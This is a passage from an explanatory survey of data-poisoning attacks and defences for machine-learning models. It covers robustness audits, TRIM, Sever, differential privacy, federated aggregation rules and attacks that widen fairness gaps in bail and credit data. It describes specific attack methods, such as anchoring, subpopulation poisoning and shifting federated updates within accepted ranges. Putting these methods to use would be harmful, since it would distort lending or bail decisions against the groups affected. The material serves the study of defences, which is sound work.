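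Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with those of Koh's team, because the two studies assumed attackers with different powers. The findings are still compatible.

How the developer chose the penalty matters most. Koh's team increased it without checking whether this helped. A developer with trusted data would keep a stronger penalty only if it lowered the loss on that data, and would have chosen a weaker one for the emails if that had lowered the loss more.

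The filter probably matters too, because a penalty is good at limiting the influence of extreme records. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues didn't filter their training data, so the attacker could use any pixel values in the permitted range. In the email experiments, the filter had already removed the most extreme records. Koh and colleagues cite research by Demontis and others that supports this explanation. In that research, which used no filter and only about 500 training images, attacks were more effective against models with weaker penalties.

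The stability bound is also consistent with both results, because it limits how far the weights move but not how many decisions change. A stronger penalty shrinks the scores as well, bringing applicants closer to a threshold set at zero. Once the penalty is very strong, doubling $\lambda$ roughly halves every score, so $\lambda g$ stays about the same and the extra penalty adds no protection.

For a lender, the trusted data are the difficult part. Ordinary cross-validation, which tunes the penalty on portions of the training file, would not help in the same way, because every portion would contain poison. A larger trusted set is not always better. In these tests, where the attacker could see the trusted set, the developer did better with a smaller one on two of the three image pairs. The experiments also covered only attacks on overall accuracy. A random sample of 500 trusted loans would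 include about two from the small district, too few to show that the penalty needed changing.

### How few records would overturn a result?

The stability bound covers the worst possible data set, so it can be far too conservative for a lender's actual data. An audit of the lender's own file instead finds the smallest number of records whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) introduced this test for economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*.

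An exact answer requires too many calculations. A file of 400 records has more than a billion possible sets of four to remove, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate every record's influence on the result, remove the records with the most influence in the chosen direction, and run the analysis again. If the conclusion changes, this proves it was fragile, but if it doesn't, removing some other small set might still change it.

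Their most striking example is a trial in Mexico that gave some communities more access to microcredit (small loans to poor households). Among 16,561 households, the estimated effect on business profits was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Removing one household made the estimate positive, and removing 15, less than 0.1% of the sample, made it positive and statistically significant.

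The sign of an uncertain estimate is easy to reverse, but some precise estimates were fragile too. In a study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, winning a lottery for coverage in Oregon had clearly positive effects on several measures of health. Removing about 0.5% of the sample reversed the sign for most of these measures. The results of a study of cash payments to poor Mexican families were much sturdier. In its last period, reversing the effect on the families who received the money required removing 6.6% of the records.

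Broderick and colleagues trace a result's fragility to the size of the effect relative to the noise in individual records. Collecting more data makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce that noise, so the share of records needed to overturn the result doesn't grow with the sample. In the loan example, too, the safe share was 0.25% for both 10,000 and a million records.

Removing outliers did not solve the problem. The cash-payment study had already excluded better-off households with very high spending. Removing three more households made the payments' effect on the remaining better-off households statistically insignificant.

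These audits can rule out some attacks, although they were not designed to detect them. Suppose a lender proves that removing any set of up to 50 records from its file would leave a decision unchanged. If the file contains up to 50 invented loans, they cannot have caused the decision, because it would be the same without them. The lender does not need to know which records are false. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who deleted genuine records, as in the experiment with the children, because an audit cannot restore missing records.

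### Proving that no small group matters

This argument requires proof that no small set of records would overturn the decision, which influence scores cannot provide. In the earlier example, a line through the origin was fitted to 100 genuine records at $x=0.5$, $y=0.25$. Adding two false records at $x=10$, $y=0$ lowers its slope from 0.5 to 0.056. Influence functions estimate that removing either false record would raise the slope by 0.025, and removing both by 0.05. In fact, removing one raises it to 0.1, and removing both restores it to 0.5. Each false record keeps the slope low when the other is removed, so neither looks very important, an effect statisticians call masking.

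Recalculating the scores after each removal would solve this example, because the second record's estimated influence rises to 0.08 once the first is removed. But Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* that any method that removes one record at a time can miss records that matter only in combination. Their algorithms give proven bounds on how many records must be removed to reverse the sign of one weight in a linear regression.

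They tested versions of these algorithms on a set of Boston house prices, using every pair of features. For most pairs, their upper and lower limits were within a factor of two of each other. Some conclusions would survive losing half the data, but others that had seemed stable under the one-at-a-time method turned out to be fragile.

The running time of Moitra and Rohatgi's more practical general method grows roughly as $n^d$ for $n$ records and $d$ features, so the number of features is the main difficulty. The value of $n^d$ is 250,000 for 500 records with two features and $10^{80}$ for 10,000 records with 20 features. They also proved, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, that no exact method can avoid this kind of growth.

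Some special cases, such as comparing a treated group with an untreated one, are much easier. Freund and Hopkins (2023) give fast exact methods for this comparison in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*. To erase a positive effect, an auditor need only consider removing the highest results from the treated group and the lowest from the untreated group. For general regressions, they used optimisation software, which left wide gaps between the upper and lower limits on some datasets. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, later found an efficient way to certify regressions with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of records.

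That is about the size of many loan files, but the certificate covers only the sign of one weight in a linear regression. A lender needs to know whether an applicant's score stays above a threshold, and that score depends on all the weights, usually in a logistic regression. A proof that late payments still count against applicants would therefore not show that the decision on a particular applicant was safe.

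### Influence in neural networks

The Hessian shortcut is only approximate for neural networks, but Koh and Liang's first results were encouraging. They tested a small network of 2,616 weights whose training had not fully converged, and added a correction to make its loss curve upward in every direction near the trained weights. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing a record was 0.86.

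Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that their quality could depend on whether training had penalised large weights. Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explained much of the error. They found that a network's influence estimates are a poor match for the effect of retraining from scratch without the record. The estimates are much closer to the effect of adjusting the finished network to do without the record, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. They could help an auditor trace a diagnostic model's mistake to certain scans, but they do not show what the model would have been like if a hospital had never supplied those scans.

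Researchers now call this work data attribution. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) considers an auditor who has the finished model but no record of how it was trained. It judges faster estimates against the results of training that model further. Simple gradient methods were sometimes accurate, but their accuracy fell as the further training went on. Influence functions were steadier but, surprisingly, less accurate.

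*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a more accurate method, based on the metagradients that Engstrom and colleagues had used to poison an image network. The metagradient for a record's weight in the training loss gives that record's influence on the finished model. *MAGIC* used these influences to predict the effect of removing groups of records, and its predictions came close to the results of actual retraining. But the auditor must be able to rerun the original training with the same random choices, and each model prediction under investigation needs its own pass back through the run, which takes as much computation as several training runs. A manufacturer could do this for a few disputed diagnoses, but a hospital that bought only the finished model could not.

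Computing time can also determine which attacks are practical. Koh and colleagues used influence functions to poison the Enron spam filter. Their attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, mostly because of calculations with the inverse Hessian. A different attack reached the same error in 27 seconds.

None of these estimates limits what a false record could do to a network, and the stability bound does not apply because a network's loss is not convex. Developers can instead cap the size of each record's gradient at every training step, which is called clipping. Differential privacy combines clipping with random noise.

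## Training that tolerates a share of false records, since 2018

Clipping is one of a group of methods that don't require knowing which records are false. The developer assumes that most records are sound and trains the model in a way that limits how much the rest can affect it. Some of these methods discard records, as the filters did, but they select them by their effect on the fit and repeat the selection after every refit.

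### Keeping the records that fit best

Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM alongside their attack on the warfarin model. The developer has a file of $N$ records and believes that $n$ of them are genuine. TRIM has four steps:

1. Fit a linear regression to all $N$ records.
2. Measure each record's distance from the fitted model, and keep the $n$ records with the smallest errors.
3. Refit the model to those $n$ records.
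4. Go back to step 2 with the whole file, so that a discarded record can return, and stop when the loss no longer falls.

The loss on the kept records cannot rise from one round to the next, so the procedure always ends. In the researchers' tests, it took at most a few dozen rounds.

In the earlier example of a line through the origin, two false records at $x=10$, $y=0$ lowered the slope from 0.5 to 0.056 and hid each other from influence scores. The fitted line is off by 0.56 at each false record and by 0.22 at each of the 100 genuine ones, so TRIM removes the false pair in one round, and the next fit restores the slope of 0.5.

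If the same pair is at $x=40$, TRIM fails. The first fitted line has a slope of about 0.004 and misses the false records by 0.16 and the genuine ones by 0.25, so TRIM drops two genuine records, keeps both false ones and stops with the slope still near 0.004. Jagielski and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, which rules out positions this extreme, but TRIM still depends on a reasonable first fit.

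Their guarantee applies to the best possible choice of $n$ records and weights, the one with the lowest loss of all. Let $q$ be the ratio of false records to genuine ones, and $L^*$ the loss of a model trained on the genuine records alone. The $n$ genuine records are one possible choice, so the best choice has a total loss of at most $nL^*$. At least $(1-q)n$ of the records it keeps are genuine, and their average squared error is therefore at most

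$$\frac{L^*}{1-q}$$

With $q=20\%$, that is 1.25 times the clean loss. The bound holds however the attacker chose the false records and however the genuine ones are distributed. But no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best set of records to keep, and TRIM missed it when the false pair was at $x=40$. The bound also leaves out up to $qn$ genuine records, or 2,000 in a file with 10,000 genuine loans and $q=20\%$.

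The developer also has to supply $n$, which the developer doesn't know in a real attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with estimated poisoning rates from 0% to 10%. Underestimates left false records in the file, overestimates removed useful genuine records, and both raised the error on new cases.

Jagielski and colleagues found that TRIM kept the median increase in mean squared error to 6.1% across all their attacks, models and datasets. A fifth of the attacks raised the error by more than 27.2%. On one dataset, with $q=20\%$, the error reached 2.39 times the clean level. This is well above the bound of 1.25, probably because TRIM had not found the best choice of records, although the bound covers error on training records and the test used new ones.

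These are corrected figures. One version of the paper by Jagielski and colleagues put every TRIM error within 1% of the error without poisoning. The researchers later reported that a bug in their code had made an earlier version's results look too good. TRIM still did much better than the older defences after the correction. On one dataset, Huber regression's error was 132 times TRIM's, RONI's was 20 times and RANSAC's was 17.5 times. RANSAC fits models to random samples and rejects a model if too many records lie far from it.

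Huber regression often did worse than no defence. Huber's loss limits the effect of a record's distance from the line, but a record with extreme features still has high leverage. RANSAC needs a sample without false records. The warfarin model had 167 weights, and even if only 4% of the records are false, a random sample of 167 has less than one chance in 900 of containing none. RONI tests records one at a time, but each false record did little damage alone.

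TRIM is designed for models that predict a number. Trimming a yes-or-no model's training records by their loss would miss the ten invented defaults, just as the training-loss filter did.

### Looking for a common direction

The two false records at $x=40$ did nearly all the damage while staying close to the fitted line. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures how hard each record pulls on the model by its gradient, which for squared error is the error multiplied by the features. When the model has no penalty, the gradients of all the records add up to zero at the trained weights. A small group of false records that holds the model away from the best fit to the genuine records must therefore have larger gradients, on average, than the genuine records. Each false record at $x=40$ has a gradient of 6.2, fifty times the size of a genuine record's.

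With hundreds of features, the length of a gradient is a poor guide, because chance differences in every feature add up and give ordinary records long gradients too. But false records that work together have to pull in roughly the same direction. Sever searches for that direction:

1. Train the model, and calculate the gradient $g_i$ of every record and the average gradient $\bar g$.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which the gradients are most spread out. This is a standard matrix calculation.
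3. Give each record the score $\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$, which is large if its gradient lies far along that direction.
4. Remove records with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat until the spread is below a set limit.

The limit on spread is what makes a guarantee possible. Suppose the genuine gradients have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, and a share $\eta$ of the file is false. If the false gradients all lie at distance $D$ from the genuine average, they shift the overall average by $\eta D$ and add about $\eta D^2$ to the variance. If Sever tolerates extra variance of about $\sigma^2$, then $D$ can be at most $\sigma/\sqrt\eta$, so

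$$\text{shift}=\eta D\le\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$$

If 1% of the records are false, the shift is at most a tenth of $\sigma$. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, with at least 90% probability, Sever ends at weights where the slope of the true average loss is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt\eta$, plus a term for imperfect training. If the loss is bowl-shaped, the true average loss at those weights is close to its minimum. The bound does not include the number of features, whereas simpler ways of removing outliers tolerate a smaller share of false records as features are added.

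The proof requires enough data and a known limit $\sigma$ on the spread of the genuine gradients. Diakonikolas and colleagues say real data often have a few directions with very large natural spread, which would make $\sigma$ large and the guarantee weak.

The guarantee is also too loose to rule out a small targeted attack. For the ten invented defaults, $\eta$ is 0.1%. A reasonable value for $\sigma$ is 0.3, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% rate, so $\sigma\sqrt\eta$ is about 0.0095 even without the constant. At the lender's original forecasts, the ten records shift the average gradient by only 0.0009.

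The experiments used a simpler version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the records in each of a few rounds. The developer sets that share from the poisoning rate, so this version needs the same kind of estimate as TRIM.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict the effect of candidate drugs on proteins, using 3,084 records with 410 features. They designed false records to pass the older filters while pushing every weight in the model towards zero. When they added one false record for every ten clean ones, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the other defences, compared with 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other defences did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly removed genuine records.

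The other main test used the Enron emails and the attack method that Koh and colleagues developed to evade filters. With 1% of the data poisoned, the worst attack raised Sever's error from 3% to 7.3%, while the other defences had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% poisoned, Sever's error reached 13.5%. Some false emails had no gradient in the first round because the model classified them correctly, and they began to do damage only after Sever had removed others. With a third round of removal, Sever kept the error to 7.4% or less against the six attacks that had beaten it. The researchers picked the attack settings that raised Sever's error most, but an attacker who designed the whole method around Sever might raise it further.

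### Clipping and noise

A developer can also keep every record but limit how much each one affects the model. Each training step usually adjusts the model's weights using the average gradient of a batch of records. With clipping, the developer shortens any record's gradient that exceeds a chosen limit to that limit before taking the average. If the limit is 1 and the batch has 100 records, replacing one record changes the average by at most 0.02.

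That small change alters the weights, which alters the gradients of all the other records at the next step. In a neural network these differences can grow from step to step, so clipping alone does not limit the final effect. The developer therefore adds enough random noise to each average to hide the change any one record could cause. The same training file can then produce many different models, and an attacker can only change how likely each one is.

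Differential privacy puts a number on this. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training files that differ in one record. Training has privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every possible outcome,

$$\Pr[\text{outcome}\mid D']\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome}\mid D]$$

An outcome can be any fact about the trained model, such as "it refuses this applicant". The definition was meant to protect people in the data, since an observer cannot learn much about a record that barely affects the result. The same property limits how much an attacker can change the result with a false record.

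Each false record can multiply the probability by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so an attacker with $k$ of them can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

| False records | Largest factor, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Largest factor, $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 148 | 1.6 |
| 100 | $5\times10^{21}$ | 148 |

Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that refuses a certain good borrower. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, two false records can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. For ten false records the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, ten false records can raise the chance to at most 1.6%, but the lender has to add about ten times as much noise, which makes the model less accurate.

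The formula does not include the size of the file, so this bound allows the attacker the same number of records in a file of 10,000 loans as in a file of a million. The stability bound for penalised logistic regression allowed more as the file grew. A larger file still helps, because the noise is then small compared with the combined effect of the genuine records, and the lender can use a lower $\varepsilon$.

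Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, analysed this defence and then attacked it. They defined a loss for the attacker, such as the distance between the trained model and the one the attacker wants, and proved that $k$ false records cannot reduce its average below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times the original. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes at least $\ln(10)/\varepsilon$ records, which is five when $\varepsilon=0.5$. Clipping with the usual bell-curve noise meets only a weaker definition of differential privacy, which allows a small extra probability $\delta$ beyond the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. Under that definition, enough false records might reduce the attacker's loss to zero.

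Their experiments added noise either to the training objective or to the finished weights, without clipping. In one test, they trained a logistic regression with $\varepsilon=0.1$ on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients to recognise abnormal vertebrae. The attacker knew everything except the random noise, and wanted ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae to get a normal result. The attacker could alter the features of up to 100 records, and altering enough of them made the wrong answer more likely than not by the paper's average measure. For 100 records the theoretical limit $e^{k\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000, so it guaranteed no protection.

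Ma and colleagues found that none of their attacks did as much damage as the theory allows. A lender could not tell from these experiments whether private training is safer in practice than the proof guarantees or whether better attacks were available.

### Joint training without shared records

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) points out that banks have regulatory and competitive reasons to keep transaction data to themselves. Hospitals, too, have to protect patient records. Both can still train models jointly through federated learning, in which a central server combines the participants' proposed weight changes. Each round of training starts from the latest combined model. The Chinese bank WeBank has used this method to predict credit risk.

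The server cannot filter records it does not receive, so defences work on the proposed changes to the model, known as updates. Suppose four honest banks propose raising the weight on late payments by 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, and a fifth proposes lowering it by 2. The mean of the five is −0.30, so the dishonest bank has reversed the change. The median is 0.12, as is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest proposals before averaging. Capping the length of every update at 0.2 before averaging gives 0.064, which has the right sign but is too small. A rule called Krum picks the single update closest to its nearest neighbours.

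An attacker who knows the rule can stay within the range it accepts. One method takes the average honest update and shifts each weight by a small multiple of the spread of the honest banks' updates. If the fifth bank proposed 0.10, nobody could tell it from an honest participant, and it could repeat the shift in every round. Such an attacker can make larger shifts undetected when the honest banks' customers differ more.

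Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that researchers have assumed attackers far stronger than any real one. In published attacks, the attacker often controls up to 25% of the participants. For a phone keyboard with a billion users, that means 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at the paper's estimate of $25 each. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only falsify data, and 0.01% for those who can send any update they like.

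At those rates, none of the tested attacks reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point when the server used a robust rule, and a simple cap on the length of updates worked as well as the complicated rules. The attacks had little effect mainly because the server uses only a few phones in each round. In one experiment it chose 50 of 34,000 participants, so with 0.01% of them compromised, about one round in 200 included an attacker.

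This reasoning does not apply to banks and hospitals, which all take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that these institutions sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, so an outsider would struggle to control their updates for long, and an insider would risk prosecution. The researchers therefore tested only false data from a small share of the institutions' customers. With 50 institutions, the false data had no effect even on a plain average of their updates.

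The argument is convincing about outside hackers but less so about a dishonest participant. A contract deters cheating only if someone can prove it, which is hard when the server never sees the records. The experiments also used only handwriting, small photographs and shopping histories, and measured only attacks on overall accuracy. They did not cover more specific attacks, such as a lender making its best customers look risky to rivals.

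### When only a few hospitals take part

Medical collaborations often involve far fewer than 50 institutions. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) used real data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions to test eight ways of combining updates. A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything. The models detected heart disease, predicted breast cancer survival and classified skin lesions. Each participant and each pair of participants took a turn as the attacker.

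Some rules have no theoretical guarantee with so few participants. Krum needs at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, so its guarantee does not cover the four hospitals in the heart data. If two of those four attack, none of the rules' guarantees hold. A single dishonest hospital is 25% of the group, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues called unrealistic for phones.

Giving larger hospitals more weight can let one hospital control the result. One centre held 53.4% of the skin images, so a median weighted by the number of images was that centre's update, whatever the other five sent. When this centre sent false updates, the size-weighted rules that depended on it lost 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the types of lesion.

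Malkani also repeated each run without the attacking hospital, to separate the damage done by the attack from the loss of that hospital's honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked and every centre had equal weight, the robust rules lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its honest images were missing and another 2.3 to 3.8 points because of its false updates. A better rule for combining updates could not have recovered the loss from the missing images.

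The equal-weight rules had a drawback even without an attack, because they discounted whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. A median treats an honest hospital with unusual patients much like an attacker. In the heart data, the discounted hospital was the smallest one, in Switzerland, with 6% of the patients.

For this reason the plain mean is sometimes safer. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) argues for averaging when attackers can change only labels, and cites earlier work whose title calls the mean "more robust than robust aggregators" under such attacks. Suppose five hospitals with different patients would honestly send updates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, which have a mean and a median of 0.3. If one of the last two flips some of its labels and its update falls to 0, the mean drops to 0.2 but the median drops to 0.1.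 If the same hospital could send any number, an update of −10 would lower the mean to −1.8 and leave the median at 0.1.

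## Attacks on groups in bail and credit data, since 2020

A bail model that is wrong about 30% of defendants gets the same accuracy score whether its errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on one racial group. Before 2020, most research on poisoning measured the average error. Researchers then began to design attacks that change which group a model treats badly while leaving the average almost unchanged.

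These attacks could serve some new motives. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues suggest in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) that someone could poison a government agency's model to make it look unfair and so discredit it, or could bias loan decisions for profit. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans, Biggio and Castillo imagine that the developer of a tool for predicting reoffending selects training data that count against a certain group.

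### Measuring a gap between groups

Fairness researchers compare how often a model makes a favourable decision, such as a loan or release before trial, for two groups $A$ and $B$. The simplest measure is the parity gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates:

$$\lvert\Pr(\text{approve}\mid A)-\Pr(\text{approve}\mid B)\rvert$$

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses the ratio of the two rates instead. Under its four-fifths rule, the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one.

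The opportunity gap compares only the people who deserve approval, such as borrowers who would repay:

$$\lvert\Pr(\text{approve}\mid A,\text{repays})-\Pr(\text{approve}\mid B,\text{repays})\rvert$$

The odds gap makes the same comparison for borrowers who would default as well, and takes the larger of the two differences.

These measures can give different results. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from a majority group, of whom 900 would repay, and 100 from a minority group, of whom 70 would repay. In both groups it approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so the odds gap is zero. But it approves 83% of the majority and 69% of the minority, a parity gap of 14 percentage points.

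A developer can add a fairness constraint to training, which means looking for the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays below a chosen limit. But the developer can measure that gap only on the training data, which the attacker may have poisoned.

### Attacks that widen the gap

Biggio had helped to develop the 2012 attack on support vector machines, and Solans and colleagues kept its bilevel method but changed the attacker's goal. Their attacker pretends that everyone in the disadvantaged group deserves a favourable decision and that nobody in the advantaged group does, then chooses false records that make the model as wrong as possible by that standard:

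$$W=\sum_{\text{disadvantaged}}\ell(\theta;x,\text{favourable})+\frac{n_d}{n_a}\sum_{\text{advantaged}}\ell(\theta;x,\text{unfavourable})$$

The ratio of the group sizes, $n_d/n_a$, gives both groups the same total weight. Maximising $W$ pushes the model to refuse more people in the disadvantaged group and approve more in the advantaged one.

They tested the attack on the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 after investigating a commercial risk tool of that name. Their version covers 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, labelled by whether each was rearrested within two years. They designed false records against logistic regression and tried them on that and five other kinds of model. The poisoning rate ran from 5% to 30%, but the paper does not say whether that is a share of the clean records or of the total. In the paper's charts, accuracy stayed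 at roughly 60% to 67%, while the parity gap ranged from about 30 points to about 80. The attack had less effect on decision trees and random forests. An ordinary attack on accuracy changed the gap far less.

Attackers who had only similar data, not the real training set, could also widen the gap. But above a rate of about 20%, their results became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell sharply, which would make the attack easier to notice.

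In a test on artificial data, the attack worked mostly by giving the advantaged group undeserved favourable decisions. Poisoning the model reduced wrongful refusals in the disadvantaged group, so an auditor who counted only those would have seen an improvement.

Mehrabi and colleagues tried two attacks on COMPAS, on a dataset about drug use, and on German Credit, a set of 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks. They compared men with women. Their influence attack follows a gradient to increase

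$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d(x_i)$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other, $\bar z$ is the average of $z_i$, and $d(x_i)$ is how far the model places person $i$ on the favourable side of its threshold. The sum grows as the advantaged group's scores pull ahead. A second term rewards damage to accuracy, and the attacker chooses the balance between them.

The anchoring attack needs no gradients. The attacker picks a real person with a good label from the disadvantaged group, then adds false records with the same features and group but a bad label. For the advantaged group, the attacker does the reverse. The ten invented defaults worked in much the same way.

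Mehrabi and colleagues also published their results as charts, without exact figures for accuracy or the gaps. The influence attack widened the gaps most. Anchoring usually widened them more than the method of Solans and colleagues did, and its designers recommend it to attackers who want to leave accuracy mostly intact. The accuracy attack that Koh and colleagues had used against filters raised the error but had little effect on fairness. The attacks added as many as one false record for every clean one. Even at the 10% rate, they added 80 invented applicants to the 800 German Credit records used for training.

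### Why a fairness constraint can help the attacker

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that training with a fairness constraint can make a model easier to poison. They trained logistic regressions on COMPAS data with limits on the equalised-odds gap between two racial groups. In their more restricted attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine records to add, with their labels unchanged. A clerk who decides which case files reach the developer would have that power. The added records equalled 10% of the number of clean records.

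| Limit on the training gap | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Gap on new cases, clean | Gap on new cases, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 87.6% | 21 points | 26 points |
| 10 points | 94.0% | 80.6% | 11 points | 29 points |
| 1 point | 93.5% | 73.1% | 6 points | 37 points |
| Zero | 87.4% | 71.6% | 7 points | 53 points |

Under attack, the models with the strictest fairness limits became the least accurate and the most unfair. They met those limits on the training data, but the poisoned data no longer resembled the defendants in the test data.

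The attack exploits the way the constraint weights records. Of about 2,111 clean training records, about 152 (7.2%) belonged to the smaller racial group and had the less common label, compared with about 670 from the larger group with the same label. The constraint requires similar error rates in these two sets, so a record in the small set changes its set's rate about 4.4 times as much as one in the large set. The attacker added about 211 records, most of them to the small set, where they could outnumber the genuine ones. A model trained without the constraint got nearly all the added records wrong, and they had little effect on it. A constrained model had to fit some of them, which reduced its accuracy on the larger group.

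The COMPAS test exaggerates the danger. Logistic regression is only 66.6% accurate on the original data, so Chang and colleagues first deleted the 40% of records that were hardest for a model to predict. This also shrank the vulnerable set from about 16% of the data to 7%. On Adult, a US census dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000 a year, attackers who added only genuine records lowered the constrained models' accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Those who could also flip labels lowered accuracy more, from 93.8% to 80.9% with the one-point limit and from 94.3% to 89.3% with no constraint.

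The kind of fairness constraint also affects a model's robustness to poisoning. In *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a master's thesis at Louvain, Ruiz Guinazu (2026) compared two constrained forms of logistic regression on five datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit. The Zafar model limits the covariance between a person's group and their distance from the decision threshold, the quantity that Mehrabi's influence attack increases. The maximum-entropy model limits the covariance between the group and the predicted probability.

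The attack designed by Solans and colleagues raised the Zafar model's average parity gap from 7.4 to 21.5 points with poisoned points at 15% of the training set. The model's accuracy stayed flat, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the change. The maximum-entropy model's gap reached only 6.3 points, but its accuracy fell, from about 80% to 73% on a dataset of law students.

The attack had no statistically significant effect on an unconstrained model, and the thesis concludes that the constraint alone creates the vulnerability. That conclusion is too strong, because Solans and colleagues widened the gap in ordinary logistic regression, and Chang's unconstrained model lost six points of accuracy. The thesis optimised only one false record in each run, so its attack may have been weaker than the original.

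Another attack in the thesis, designed by Jo and colleagues, changes only the group recorded for some people. Suppose an unconstrained model approves 720 of 900 majority applicants (80%) and 50 of 100 minority applicants. If an attacker relabels 35 refused minority applicants as majority, both approval rates become 77%, and the unfair model passes the fairness test. At the strictest setting, this kind of attack raised the maximum-entropy model's average parity gap from 6.3 to 18.7 points.

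### Poisoning a small subpopulation

An attacker may want to harm a group much narrower than a race or a sex. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) attacked a small neural network, targeting groups of 10 to 100 people from the Adult data defined by education, race and sex. The attacker, who never saw the training set, took members of the chosen group from a separate sample, gave them the wrong label and added them to the training data.

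The model's accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the training data contained two false records for every genuine one in that group. Attacks usually worked better when an algorithm found clusters of similar people than when the groups were chosen by hand. With one false record per genuine one, accuracy fell by an average of 34 percentage points in the five worst-hit clusters and by 1.4 points for everyone else.

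The figures for single clusters are less reliable. The largest reported drops are almost exactly a third, three eighths and two thirds, which suggests that some clusters had only a few people in the test set.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defence. Suppose a file of $n$ records contains $k$ separate groups, and the model decides about each group using only that group's records. An attacker then needs at most $n/k$ false records to have a better than even chance of changing the model. In outline, the smallest group has at most $n/k$ records, and adding a copy of each with the opposite label creates a tie. For 10,000 loans from 200 districts, the attacker needs at most 50 false records.

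Real models share some information between groups, so the proof does not fully describe them. No group's accuracy fell to zero in the experiments, even when false records outnumbered genuine ones two to one.

### Can any method stay accurate and fair?

A broader limit comes from Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*. The attacker is as powerful as the one in Kearns and Li's model and controls each record with probability $\eta$. The developer must choose one model from a fixed set. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that in some situations every training method ends up with a parity gap larger than necessary, by an amount on the order of

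$$\frac{\eta}{s}$$

where $s$ is the smaller group's share of the population. More data does not help. For the opportunity gap, $s$ counts only the members of a group who deserve a favourable decision, so it is smaller still. The attacker can even arrange for the model to be as accurate as possible and still unfair.

Suppose an attacker controls 100 of 10,000 loan records, or 1%. Those 100 records are equal in number to 5% of the minority's records if the minority has 2,000, 20% if it has 500, and all of them if it has only 100. In the last case, the lender cannot tell which set of records is genuine, as in the earlier example of two districts.

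Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that two natural training methods come within a constant factor of this limit, so no other method could do much better in the worst case under the same rules.

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) assumes the same kind of attacker but lets the developer use a randomised model, which recovers much of the lost accuracy. For equal approval rates, the remaining loss is on the order of $\eta$, about what an attacker could cause with no fairness constraint. For equal opportunity, it is on the order of $\sqrt\eta$, or roughly 10% when $\eta$ is 1%.

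The loan example shows why randomness helps. With 100 false records, the attacker can make an accurate and fair model appear to approve a minority group with 500 loans about 20 percentage points less often than everyone else. A developer restricted to fixed rules may have to switch to a much worse model to close that apparent gap. A developer who can use a lottery can keep the accurate model and randomly change about a fifth of its decisions for the minority. Because the minority accounts for 5% of all decisions, this changes about 1% of the total.

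But the lottery does not identify which records are false. In this example the attacker invented the original gap, so correcting it creates a real gap of about 20 points in the other direction. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem, because the reply's main gain is in accuracy. A court or lender would also have to explain why two people with identical records got different decisions.

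### Defences that remove the minority

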